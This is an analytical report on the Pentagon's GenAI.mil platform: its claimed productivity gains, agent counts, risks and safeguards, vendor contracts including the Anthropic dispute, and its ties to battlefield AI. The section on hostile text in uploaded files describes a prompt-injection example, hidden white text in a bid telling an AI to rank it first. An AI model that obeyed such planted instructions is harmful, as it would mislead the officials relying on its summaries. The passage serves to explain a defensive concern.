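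It's also unclear what the 200 hours include. At the Pentagon, "staffing" a document often means sending it to other offices for comments and approval, and a faster first draft does little to shorten that process. Suppose the 200 hours consist of 80 for gathering information, 60 for drafting and 60 for checking and approval. Cutting the drafting to five hours would save 55 hours per report instead of 195. The total saved would fall to 77,000 hours, or the work of about 37 full-time staff. This breakdown is invented too, but the savings depend heavily on whether Michael's five hours cover the whole report or only the draft.

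### Glassman's report

Glassman's story is stronger evidence than Michael's example because it is about a report that a team actually wrote. The team had lost people through the Deferred Resignation Program, the government's offer to pay staff who agreed to leave. About a week after Glassman told them to use GenAI.mil, they called the result "the best report we've written in the past five years".

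Glassman did not say how many people worked on the report or for how many hours. A week is much longer than Michael's five hours. Three people working on the report full-time for a week would have spent 120 hours, though they may have had other work to do. Glassman also gave no figure for earlier years, so we can't tell from his story how much time the team saved, if any.

Glassman relayed only the team's own opinion of the report's quality and did not mention what anyone in Congress thought of it. The team may well have been right, since a chatbot can make dull official prose clearer. But a committee staffer might care more about whether the report answered the questions in the law, which a well-written report can fail to do.

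Glassman had made a similar argument before GenAI.mil existed. In June 2025 he suggested that one person using DoN GPT, a Navy chatbot, might need only a week to write an acquisition strategy that had occupied three or four full-time staff (DefenseScoop, 2025). This prediction suggests that he expected large savings well before he heard from the team.

In April he also told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all the efficiency gains, just as it is hard to measure what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. Gains are hard to measure across the whole department because many things change at once. They are much easier to measure for a single recurring task, which a team can time with and without the tool.

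### How Agent Designer works

Google added Agent Designer, a tool for building agents without writing code, to GenAI.mil on 10 March 2026. A user describes the job in ordinary language, adds standing instructions, uploads reference documents and can supply ready-made prompts. Every later chat with that agent starts with this material in place.

For example, a sergeant who often writes award citations could upload the relevant regulation to an agent and specify the required length and format. After that, the sergeant would only have to enter what each recipient had done. Not having to explain the task again is a small but real benefit for someone who does it every week.

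Some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, according to an unnamed official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). After-action reports record the lessons of an exercise or operation, and staff estimates assess what an operation would require. Kelly's examples of uses include preparing reading material for meetings and breaking a large project into a checklist.

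The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* said that agents could take in "various data sources", that users could share them with teams "for immediate deployment", and that financial managers could build apps to analyze data. Schaeffer found the tool more limited. His agent wrote a news brief every morning but could not email it to anyone, even him. It could use only public sources and uploaded files, and he had to add colleagues one at a time to share it. He described the tool as largely a customizable chatbot builder. That is closer to what users had in the spring than the department's description is, though later updates may have removed some of these limits.

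### Counting the agents

The official told Breaking Defense that by mid-April, less than five weeks after Agent Designer became available, staff had built more than 103,000 agents and used them in more than 1.1 million sessions. A session is one use of one agent by one person. On 23 April Glassman said staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks. His count is close to the official's, but the tool had been available for six weeks by then.

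| Date | Agents | Agent sessions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-April 2026 | over 103,000 | over 1.1 million | Breaking Defense |
| 23 April | 100,000 | not given | DefenseScoop |
| 22 May, from an undated post | not given | over 870,000 | CDO Magazine |
| 12 June | more than 100,000 | not given | DefenseScoop |
| 23 June | "hundreds of thousands" | not given | CDAO |
| 23 September, repeating an earlier count | 100,000 | not given | Harper |

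The April figures average about 11 sessions per agent. Most agents probably had fewer, because a popular one can have thousands of sessions in a week. Many may have been experiments that their makers opened a few times and abandoned.

Agent use also seems to have dropped after the launch. The 1.1 million sessions in five weeks average 220,000 a week, but the official put the current rate at about 180,000. At that rate, at most about 14% of the 1.3 million people who had tried GenAI.mil by late April were using an agent in a given week. The true share must have been lower, since some people use agents repeatedly.

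The 870,000 sessions reported in May cannot be a later running total, because the total had already passed 1.1 million in April. The LinkedIn post may have used an old figure. At 180,000 sessions a week, the total would have passed 870,000 in early April, a few weeks before the date suggested by the post's user count. If the post's prompt total is that old too, the ceiling on average daily users rises to about 710,000, still less than half of 1.5 million. Or the two officials may have counted sessions differently, for example if one left out the agents that came with the tool.

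The estimate of "hundreds of thousands" of agents by late June is plausible. Staff had been building about 20,000 a week, a pace that would have brought the total to roughly 300,000. If building slowed after the first weeks, as use apparently did, the total could have been below 200,000. The department does not appear to have published an exact count since April, and journalists were still repeating 100,000 in September.

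The number of agents is a poor measure of productivity. If a hundred people each build an agent for award citations, the count rises by a hundred, but a unit that shares one good agent adds only one and has probably used its time better. Personal agents may also fall out of use quickly, because military staff often change jobs every two or three years. In September Stanley said the department was looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. He also worried that it lacked the computing capacity to put AI into everything.

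### Results from units

Collins, citing a LinkedIn post from Michael's office, wrote that the GenAI.mil Task Force's experts joined the two airborne units at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, "to reduce workflows from days to minutes". The phrase could equally describe a goal or a result, and Collins did not identify the workflows. The task force also finished first among 57 teams in a software-building contest, which is evidence of its technical skill but not of time saved in either unit. Its 180-day pilot was due to end in mid-November, and the department does not appear to have published the results.

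Vendors of other AI tools struggled to get valid feedback from operational units, according to *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*, an Army War College publication. Donovan, an AI tool that the XVIII Airborne Corps had tried, did not improve because the program paying for its licenses could not fund the fixes. Experts who work beside the troops should at least hear about such failures sooner.

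Individual successes are easier to find. Shaele Baker, who handles purchasing at a Navy weapons range, told SIGNAL Media that AI had let her small team work as if it were 30% larger. In August the Navy's Atlantic submarine force gave an award to an officer whose tool for auditing instructors' qualifications cut a review from several hours to minutes (Submarine Force Atlantic, 2026). In its announcement, the force did not say whether the officer used GenAI.mil. Both savings are believable, but they come from unusually keen users. Baker had to act as a software engineer to achieve hers, which most purchasing clerks won't do.

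Larger totals need more caution. In 2025 the U.S. Army claimed it had saved 50,000 hours, "or 5.7 years", by using its Enterprise LLM Workspace to rewrite job descriptions. That conversion counts 24 hours a day. At 2,080 working hours a year, 50,000 hours is 24 years of one person's work. The Army's personnel command had 30,000 descriptions to update, according to a separate AFCEA article. If that was the same project, the claimed saving was 100 minutes per description, which is reasonable for a routine document. But the Army was using a different tool on a large batch of similar documents, so the figure is a poor guide to what the average GenAI.mil user saves.

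A writer on military contracting warned in a DVIDS article against expecting AI to save thousands of hours across whole processes. The writer recommended improving individual tasks and said that even simple automation can cut a task from 30 minutes to five. GenAI.mil will probably save time on this scale, which still adds up when hundreds of people do the same task.

*Generative AI Adoption in the US Military*, a study from the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school, projected a much broader gain, a 17.2% rise in the military workforce's output. The institute assumed gains of 25.1% in office work and 6.5% in field work and multiplied each by the number of people doing that work. One of the studies it drew on had found that doctors spent longer on each case when they used GPT-4. The institute treated the extra time as a short-term effect of learning a new tool. That may be correct,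 but it means the institute assumed part of what it was trying to estimate.

### What a sound test would record

The Navy has come closest to measuring time savings properly. In its AI Efficiency Challenge, which began in March, it asks units to time a routine task without AI and then with it, check that quality has not dropped, and log the results in a central portal, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*. Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer, said that a senior chief in a helicopter squadron had found several ways to save time in the first week and "brought the numbers to prove it", but the article does not give those numbers.

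The method still leaves room for error. A unit that does a task by hand and then repeats it with AI may be faster the second time partly because of practice. The challenge also rewards the largest savings, so units have little reason to submit tasks where AI made no difference. The average across the portal could therefore be misleading even if every result in it is accurate.

A better test would randomly choose which teams use GenAI.mil to write similar recurring reports. Every team would log all its hours, including those spent gathering material, writing prompts, checking the draft and answering comments. Checking time matters most, because a draft that takes five hours to produce and 60 to verify may save little time. Someone outside the teams would compare each report with its sources and count the errors. Readers in Congress would judge the reports without knowing which teams had used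 AI.

The Pentagon could do this cheaply, since it already has to pay for the hundreds of such reports it writes each year. Neither GAO nor the department's inspector general appears to have published an audit of the time GenAI.mil saves, and the Navy does not appear to have released totals from its portal.

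## What can go wrong, and what safeguards are there?

The most likely failures on GenAI.mil are ordinary mistakes, such as nobody catching a made-up fact in an official document, or a user pasting in material that the site isn't cleared to hold. The safeguards protect stored data much better than they protect the accuracy of the documents staff produce, which depends mainly on users checking the output. Few users have taken the department's main training course. There appear to be no public reports of a breach, data spill or harmful error on the site, but there also appears to be no public audit that looked for one.

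### Invented facts

A language model can produce a false date or regulation number as fluently as a true one, and if the error gets into an official document, other people may act on it. Troops who spoke to DefenseScoop in December 2025 wondered whether to use GenAI.mil for rifle-range risk assessments or for weather analyses before drone flights, where an uncaught mistake could injure someone.

Models make fewer of these errors when they search the web before answering, but they still make some. If a clerk asks for the current lodging rate near a base and the search returns last year's page, the model may quote the old rate accurately, with a citation that makes it look reliable. If the search finds nothing useful, the model may guess.

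A defense official told DefenseScoop that the site seemed to draw by default on stored copies of web pages, and called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". That is too strong, since even an old page can be more accurate than what the model learned in training. But the official is right that earlier military chatbots could answer from documents that staff had chosen for the task, whereas a new user of GenAI.mil wouldn't know there was a setting to turn web content off.

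The Pentagon has not published an error rate for GenAI.mil. The site receives an average of roughly 600,000 prompts per working day, so if one answer in 100 contained an invented fact, it would produce about 6,000 such answers a day. Many would be harmless, but users would have to catch the ones that weren't.

The department mostly leaves checking the output to users. The site carries a reminder to double-check everything, Lopez reported at the launch. When ChatGPT and Grok were added in August, Lopez wrote that users could get "a first, second and third opinion". Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because all three can repeat the same outdated page.

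### Data above the permitted level

Officials call it a spill when someone puts classified information on a system that isn't cleared for it. GenAI.mil is cleared for nothing higher than controlled unclassified information (CUI). Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI builds AI for the military, told DefenseScoop that people naturally paste in too much context to get a better answer, including planning details and internal emails. He sells a competing product, but the habit he describes is plausible. An officer who wants help with one slide might paste in a whole email thread without noticing that a colleague had mentioned something classified.

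The green banner on the site helps only if the officer recognizes the problem. Correct markings would make the problem easier to recognize, but *Management Advisory* (2026), from the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, raised concerns about how the department's organizations mark controlled unclassified information (CUI).

Staff were mishandling information long before GenAI.mil. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed earlier reports on the use of unclassified networks and outside messaging systems for sensitive matters. It recommended better training for senior officials on electronic devices. A separate report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2025) repeated that point. Neither report is about AI, but many of the same people can now use GenAI.mil.

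The site may still have made spills less damaging overall. Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official, told Fox News that some staff had "probably" been using AI on their home computers and now had a safer place to experiment, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Rugge and Schaeffer went further in *A first look at GenAI.mil*, writing that staff could use it for official work "without risking data spillage". That is true of controlled unclassified information (CUI) but not of classified information. The site probably lowered the risk among people who would otherwise have used a public chatbot, and raised it among those who had never used AI at work. No published data show which group is larger.

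The suppliers have partly explained where prompts go. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises that data stays in the government environment and does not train the company's public or commercial models, and Google made a similar promise about its public models. Neither promise covers who inside the department can read a prompt or how long the department keeps it.

### Harmless items that add up

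Unclassified documents can reveal sensitive information when combined. If one soldier uploads a fuel order to GenAI.mil, another a leave calendar and a third a request for cold-weather clothing, the three together could reveal which unit is leaving, when, and roughly where it is going. Under US classification rules, a compilation of unclassified facts can itself be classified.

A user can upload ten files in a single chat and get a summary that is more sensitive than any of them. An intruder who reached the millions of files that users have uploaded could also combine them into something more sensitive. Schaeffer wrote in DefenseScoop that the model cannot refer back to a user's previous chats, possibly for security reasons. That keeps the model from combining conversations, but it would not stop a person with access to the stored records from doing so.

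AI's ability to connect records could expose a military plan, though the published evidence for this risk is indirect. In a March 2026 report that Rogelberg described, experts told GAO that AI could make it easier to cross-reference government data, and that organizations might use the data for unintended purposes. GAO, which was concerned with government data in general, asked the White House budget office to give agencies more guidance on privacy risks.

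### Hostile text in uploaded files

A model receives the user's request and the contents of a file as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from material it is supposed to summarize. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a document or web page, a technique called prompt injection. For example, a supplier could add white text to a bid, instructing any AI system to rank that bid first. A contracting officer who uploads five bids and asks for a comparison might get a slanted summary and see nothing odd.

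The site's Impact Level 5 certification gives little protection against hidden instructions in a file, because an authorized user uploads the file. Defenses in the model and the surrounding software matter more. OpenAI says its version of ChatGPT for the site has safeguards in both, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Pentagon added it after months of security testing. OpenAI's announcement does not include test results for hidden instructions.

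The site's limited features also reduce the possible damage. In the spring, agents could not send email, so a hidden instruction could distort an agent's answer but could not make it email files to an outsider. The department will weaken that protection if it gives agents the connections that users want.

### Agents with poor instructions

A bad instruction in an agent can spoil every answer until someone notices, whereas a badly worded prompt spoils only one. If a contracting clerk builds an agent from a superseded regulation and shares it with the office, everyone's drafts will contain the same outdated clause. Since August, staff have also been able to build customized versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, according to Vincent.

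Such a fault can go unnoticed. At the Hudson Institute event in June, Joe Kochan, who runs a consortium of companies working on wireless technology for the military, said a language model the government had installed for cybersecurity was stripping attachments from emails to him. The senders did not realize the files were gone, according to the event transcript. Kochan did not name the system, and nothing suggests that it was part of GenAI.mil.

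The department encouraged users to share their agents, but it does not appear to have published a rule requiring agents to be tested first.

### Loss of skill and attention

Some of the personnel DefenseScoop interviewed worried that troops would not learn to write or do routine tasks on their own. Users may also stop paying attention, since someone who has checked 50 good summaries will probably check the next one less carefully.

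Both problems weaken the checking the department relies on. A sergeant who has never written an evaluation without AI may not notice what a generated one leaves out. But people can also learn from a draft, as the infantry corporal did when his AI-assisted procedures covered points he had not considered. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Cody, 2026) argues that corporate AI is eroding discipline, but that is an outside critic's opinion. No study of skills among the site's users appears to be public.

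When Dan Patt raised this problem at Hudson, Michael replied that "there's risks in everything" and then discussed training and written policies. He didn't say how either would keep people attentive.

### Policy and training

| Safeguard | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Level 5 | outsiders reading or altering stored data | false answers, hidden instructions in files |
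| On-screen banner | users forgetting what they may share | sensitive material that users don't recognize |
| Reminder to check output | invented facts | users who are rushed or don't know the subject |
| Written policy | clearly forbidden uses | honest mistakes, unclear rules |
| Training | poor prompts, weak checking, over-sharing | everyone who has not taken it |

Michael said the policies "are written out clearly". They are clearer than they were at launch, but the rule for Marines on health data would still confuse a careful reader.

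Training could address most of the user errors, but by June only 50,000 people, about 3% of users, had signed up for the department's main course, an hour-long session with Google, according to DefenseScoop. The share who had finished it may be lower. The course still had a waiting list six months after the department promised free training to all employees. At 50,000 people every six months, training the other 1.45 million users would take more than 14 years. The department could easily require the course, since an hour is only about 0.05% of a working year.

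The 3% figure leaves out people who learned from the online material or took another course, such as the Marine Corps' own. The department has not published a total for all courses or any evidence that people make fewer mistakes after taking one.

### Is a chatbot like a web browser?

Michael argued that the risks of office AI are familiar. "The same rules apply to your web browser," he said at Hudson, adding that staff could search for things the department doesn't want them to, "so you have policies against it". He applied this argument only to the average employee, not to troops in combat commands.

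Comparing chatbots to search engines works for deliberate misuse. An employee who may not look something up on a work computer should not ask a chatbot about it either, and the department can write one rule for both. The comparison also works for some data handling, since typing a secret into a search box is as much a violation as typing it into a prompt.

The comparison with a web browser works less well for accuracy. A browser displays a page that somebody else wrote, and the reader can consider who wrote it and when, whereas a chatbot composes new text that may mix a correct passage with an invented one. Someone who puts that text in a memo could follow every rule about permitted use and still mislead the reader.

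People also usually type only a few words into a search engine, but they get better answers from a chatbot when they give it whole documents. Browsers set strict technical limits on code from web pages, which can be hostile, while language models have no equally firm barrier between a user's instructions and text in a file. Browser rules are therefore a reasonable start for GenAI.mil, but staff also need rules for checking sources, combining files and testing agents.

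### Audits and known incidents

The most relevant recent audit is GAO's October 2026 report on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's program for making AI safe and trustworthy. GAO found problems with staffing and with cooperation between offices. The CDAO oversees the program and also runs GenAI.mil, so the office that promotes the site is also responsible for much of the policy meant to keep it safe.

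The CDAO had filled only three of its 10 authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the blog Bot Mutiny, reports that GAO expected the vacancies to remain while the office reorganized, and that 29 of the program's 64 planned tasks were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to write one and to address the staffing needs.

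GAO also asked 10 military organizations about one AI project each. Four said their project had no requirements matching the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These answers are weak evidence about an office chatbot, because the projects included automatic target recognition and GAO warned against generalizing from the sample.

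The DoD Office of Inspector General found in a November 2024 report that the CDAO needed to act to ensure effective AI governance. The inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), announced on 29 June, will check the status of open recommendations from that report and four others. The announcement does not mention GenAI.mil.

The lack of publicly reported incidents is only slightly reassuring. The department would have good reason to keep a spill of classified information quiet, and people may not notice an invented fact in a memo.

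## Which companies supply the AI, and on what terms?

Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI supply the models on GenAI.mil, but only Google's Gemini was available on the site when Michael gave the figure of 1.5 million. A fourth company, Anthropic, won a Pentagon contract alongside the other three in 2025, but then fell out with the department over how the military may use its model, Claude. The Pentagon has said very little about what it pays for the site.

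### The contracts of July 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (*CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies*, 2025). The contracts run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). The Pentagon does not appear to have published how much it has spent.

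*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Under these contracts, the companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The prototypes became the basis of AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. The companies also agreed to forecast the dangers of their own future models, according to an extract on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, doubted the contracts' premise that AI companies are especially good at such forecasting.

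The relationship between the 2025 contracts and GenAI.mil is only partly clear. The Department of War described adding ChatGPT to the site as the "adoption phase" of a partnership it formed with OpenAI in 2025, which suggests a direct link. It announced a further agreement with xAI to put Grok on the site. It does not appear to have said which contract pays for Gemini.

### Why Gemini came first

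Officials do not appear to have explained why they chose Gemini, but the most likely reason is that it was ready. Google's product already had Impact Level 5 certification when the site opened on 9 December 2025. The Pentagon signed its agreement with xAI about two weeks later, and work on a version of ChatGPT for controlled unclassified information began only in February, as Tucker reported. The department built the site in 54 days, so it probably could not have waited for the other products.

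Several accounts gave the impression that staff had a choice of models much earlier than they did. The Pentagon had only signed an agreement for Grok, but in February 2026 Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* reported that the site had "added" it three days before Christmas. Google was the only AI lab on the site when OpenAI wrote that it was "joining the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil". On 31 August, shortly before the Pentagon announced Grok's launch, Tucker wrote that no deployment had yet been announced.

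### Grok and ChatGPT arrive late

| Product | Supplier | Agreement announced | Expected | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | Google | 9 December 2025 | same day | 9 December 2025 |
| Grok for Government | xAI, later Starshield AI | 22 December 2025 | early 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| ChatGPT Mil | OpenAI | 9 February 2026 | early July 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Claude | Anthropic | none | none | not available |

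The supplier of Grok changed its name. The Pentagon signed with xAI and launched Grok as a Starshield AI product, and Fortune's Quiroz-Gutierrez called the company SpaceXAI. All three names refer to Musk's businesses.

In December the Pentagon promised that Grok would give users "real-time global insights" from Musk's social network, X, in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. When the Pentagon launched the product in August, it listed several reasoning modes, saved projects and reusable "playbooks" but did not mention X. It may have dropped the link to X or just left it out of the announcement. Live posts could help someone following an earthquake or a coup, but they would also feed rumors into the model's answers.

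The department gave no launch date when it announced ChatGPT on 9 February. In mid-June OpenAI expected the product to appear in "early July" (Kelley and Konkel, 2026, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*). It arrived about eight weeks later than that, nearly seven months after the announcement. Grok took more than eight months. Neither the Pentagon nor the companies appear to have explained the delays.

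Both waits were long compared with Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, which Google met in May. But Google already had an approved place to run its models, and the Pentagon probably had much less to check than with a new supplier. The target is therefore realistic for updates, but apparently not for a company's first product.

### What security approval involves

A former defense official who had taken part in such tests told Tucker that preparing a model for GenAI.mil is "arduous". DISA, the agency that sets the impact levels, builds an environment for the model that is separate from the public version. This requires finding enough computing power, tracking users and their security conditions, compiling the data the model will use, and anticipating what people will ask it to do.

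A product has to satisfy both DISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive systems and spies on foreign ones. While DISA builds, the NSA looks for ways to break in and ways the model could get around its restrictions. For example, testers might check whether a cleverly worded request makes the chatbot open another user's files.

The agencies do not appear to have published results for any of the three products, so outsiders can't tell whether one is safer than another. It's also unclear how much of the seven months went to testing rather than to contracts, computing power or fixing faults.

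### Why Claude is missing

Vincent reported that when GenAI.mil opened, officials said Claude would join the site along with ChatGPT and Grok. In February, Breaking Defense still said Claude might be added next. The military was already using Claude on classified networks, and Michael later said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" on those networks.

Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack without a human decision, and "mass surveillance of Americans". The details come from a September court opinion that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes. In January Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days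 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a "supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

OpenAI had already accepted the Pentagon's wording for office use, describing the models on GenAI.mil as "supporting all lawful uses" in its announcement of 9 February. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), that condition hardly matters for unclassified work. Writing an award citation, for example, involves neither autonomous weapons nor surveillance. Anthropic's limits on those uses would have made little difference on GenAI.mil, but the dispute over them kept Claude off the site.

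#### The two positions

The Pentagon argued that defense software must be available for "all lawful purposes", according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. On this view, suppliers should not add limits beyond those set by law. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that court-released emails between Amodei and Michael show them arguing over supplier restrictions rather than over access to the model.

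The Pentagon's and Anthropic's terms differ only where a use is legal but Anthropic forbids it. For example, if the law let the military buy Americans' location records from a data broker, the Pentagon's terms would let an analyst use a model to search millions of them, while Anthropic's might forbid this as mass surveillance. The Pentagon has a fair point that a company's executives are not elected to settle such questions. But the law may lag behind what AI makes possible, and a company is normally free to decide what it will sell.

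Michael gave reporters a more practical argument in September. He said it had been a mistake to depend on one model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the leading company changes every month. That is a good reason to add suppliers, but it doesn't justify excluding one.

The Pentagon could have let its contract with Anthropic lapse and bought from another supplier. The supply chain label goes further by also restricting contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. Anthropic's legal case is largely about this power to restrict contractors. In a petition of 13 October, the company argued that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive". It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic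 Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

#### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon issued two designations against Anthropic under separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes a CNN report that she ordered the department to remove the designation before her. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law.

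The second ruling leaves the exclusion in force. Michael had told a conference two weeks before it that this case was the more important one. Anthropic's October petition asks the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not yet decided whether to do so on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favored the government.

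Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon would not have to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Lin wrote that the military should have wide latitude in choosing its suppliers.

It's hard to say what staff lose by not having Claude. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. But the official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of connections to other software, such as email, rather than its models, and adding Claude would not create those connections.

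### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put AI on its classified networks. According to the German broadcaster DW, they were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a startup that makes open-source models. The list is longer than GenAI.mil's partly because it includes companies better known for cloud services or chips than for chatbots.

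These agreements are separate from the arrangements for GenAI.mil, even where the supplier is the same. Unlike GenAI.mil, the classified networks carry secret intelligence and military plans, and only people with the right clearance can use them. In February, when OpenAI was preparing ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, a spokesperson told Axios that classified work would require "a new or modified agreement".

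One of the companies said its agreement required human oversight in certain situations, according to Emirates 24|7's *Pentagon inks AI deals with Google, Microsoft, AWS, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX*. If so, the Pentagon is willing to put some conditions on use into a contract, which is hard to reconcile with its opposition to Anthropic's conditions. But the requirement may only repeat existing law or Pentagon policy, in which case it would add no new restriction on the department.

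Replacing Claude on the classified networks took longer than the Pentagon had planned. The 180-day deadline passed on 2 September. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department may have granted exceptions or extended the deadline.

### Price, data and dependence

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a price per user for any model on GenAI.mil, but the contract ceilings allow a rough estimate. If all of Google's $200 million went to the site over two years, the cost would be $100 million a year, or about $67 for each of the 1.5 million users. At 600,000 prompts per working day, that is about 67 cents a prompt. The real figures are probably much lower, because the contract was for prototypes across the military. In July 2025 the CDAO said it was working with the General Services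 Administration to use the whole government's buying power, but it did not say what discount it expected.

OpenAI's promise about data is slightly narrower than some coverage suggests. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the company will not use data from the military version of ChatGPT to train its models. OpenAI ruled out training its "public or commercial models", which would still allow it to train a model built only for the military. Such training might be useful and need not leak anything to the public, but staff would want to know about it. For Grok, the Pentagon's announcements of December and August include no promise about training, though the contract may well contain one.

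The Pentagon said that adding Grok would end "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier that is hard to leave. Until then GenAI.mil had relied on Gemini alone for almost nine months, the same mistake that Michael described with the classified networks. Staff can now choose a model for each task. One defense official told Tucker that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for working on text. If Google raised its price or lost its certification, staff could keep drafting memos with another chatbot the next day.

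Staff who switch suppliers might not be able to take their agents with them. Until the end of August, they could build agents only with Google's tool. OpenAI has custom GPTs and Grok has playbooks, but the August announcements do not mention a way to move agents between suppliers' products. An office that depends on a Gemini agent might have to rebuild and test it before leaving Google.

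## How is the office platform connected to AI on the battlefield?

GenAI.mil is an office tool, so its 1.5 million users are weak evidence that the US military is ready to fight with AI. The Pentagon's main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, is a separate product on classified networks. The CDAO now runs both. Both let people question a chatbot about uploaded documents, so some skills may carry over, but a mistake in Maven can kill people.

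### Enterprise, intelligence and warfighting

Michael gave the 1.5 million figure at SOF Week in May, in remarks that were mostly about combat. According to the Department of War, he said the Pentagon uses AI at three levels (enterprise, intelligence and warfighting) and called warfighting the most important.

Stanley listed GenAI.mil among the CDAO's enterprise projects in his testimony to Congress that month. He listed Swarm Forge, which develops semi-autonomous drone swarms, under warfighting, and two projects for sharing data between military and intelligence organizations under intelligence.

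Inside Unmanned Systems described the lowest level differently, as "a sensing and data aggregation foundation". That scheme would not include a chatbot that drafts memos. The official version is probably right, because Stanley used the same three names for the department's AI strategy, and Michael used them again at the Hudson Institute in June.

The office platform and battlefield AI overlap a little. Stanley said that some agents on GenAI.mil give "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict". This guidance is harmless when a lieutenant is studying for a course. If a planner asked about a real strike, the office chatbot would be close to a targeting decision, and the planner could not give it the classified facts needed for a good answer.

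For the intelligence level, Michael gave the example of an analyst with too much to look at. "We're not trying to remove human analysts," he said in Tampa. Software would prompt them to look at whatever was most likely to be interesting. Suppose 50 of 10,000 satellite images show a new missile launcher. An analyst who checks only the software's top 500 images will find all 50 if the software ranked them there, but will probably miss any it ranked lower. At Hudson, Michael said such tools could make analysts 10 times more effective. He presented this as an aim and gave no test result.

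His main example of warfighting was Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February. He said the department had "compressed years' worth of advancement into two months" by moving intelligence quickly into tools that help commanders decide, and by coordinating strikes with allies. In June he gave the combat example closest to what people do on GenAI.mil, which was writing the orders for a conflict. He called this a multi-week process "with tons of paper" and said AI might cut it to an hour.

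### Cheap drones and automatic weapons

Michael also promoted the Drone Dominance Program, which has $1.1 billion to buy 200,000 small, lethal drones by 2027, an average of $5,500 each. Many of the drones Ukraine uses cost less than $1,000, according to Stanley.

Under the old system, military units bought small batches of drones from a short list of approved companies. A company that improved its drone risked having to certify it again and losing its place on the list, so few did. The new program lets many companies compete in several rounds, which Michael calls gauntlets. Those that pass receive money and then face higher demands for performance, production and American-made parts. Michael expects a handful of winners.

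The program is mainly a way to buy cheap drones in bulk, although the Department of War presented it as an example of autonomous AI. The first model soldiers received at one Pennsylvania training site was a first-person-view drone, which a pilot normally steers by watching its camera feed. The program therefore shouldn't be read as an order for 200,000 autonomous weapons.

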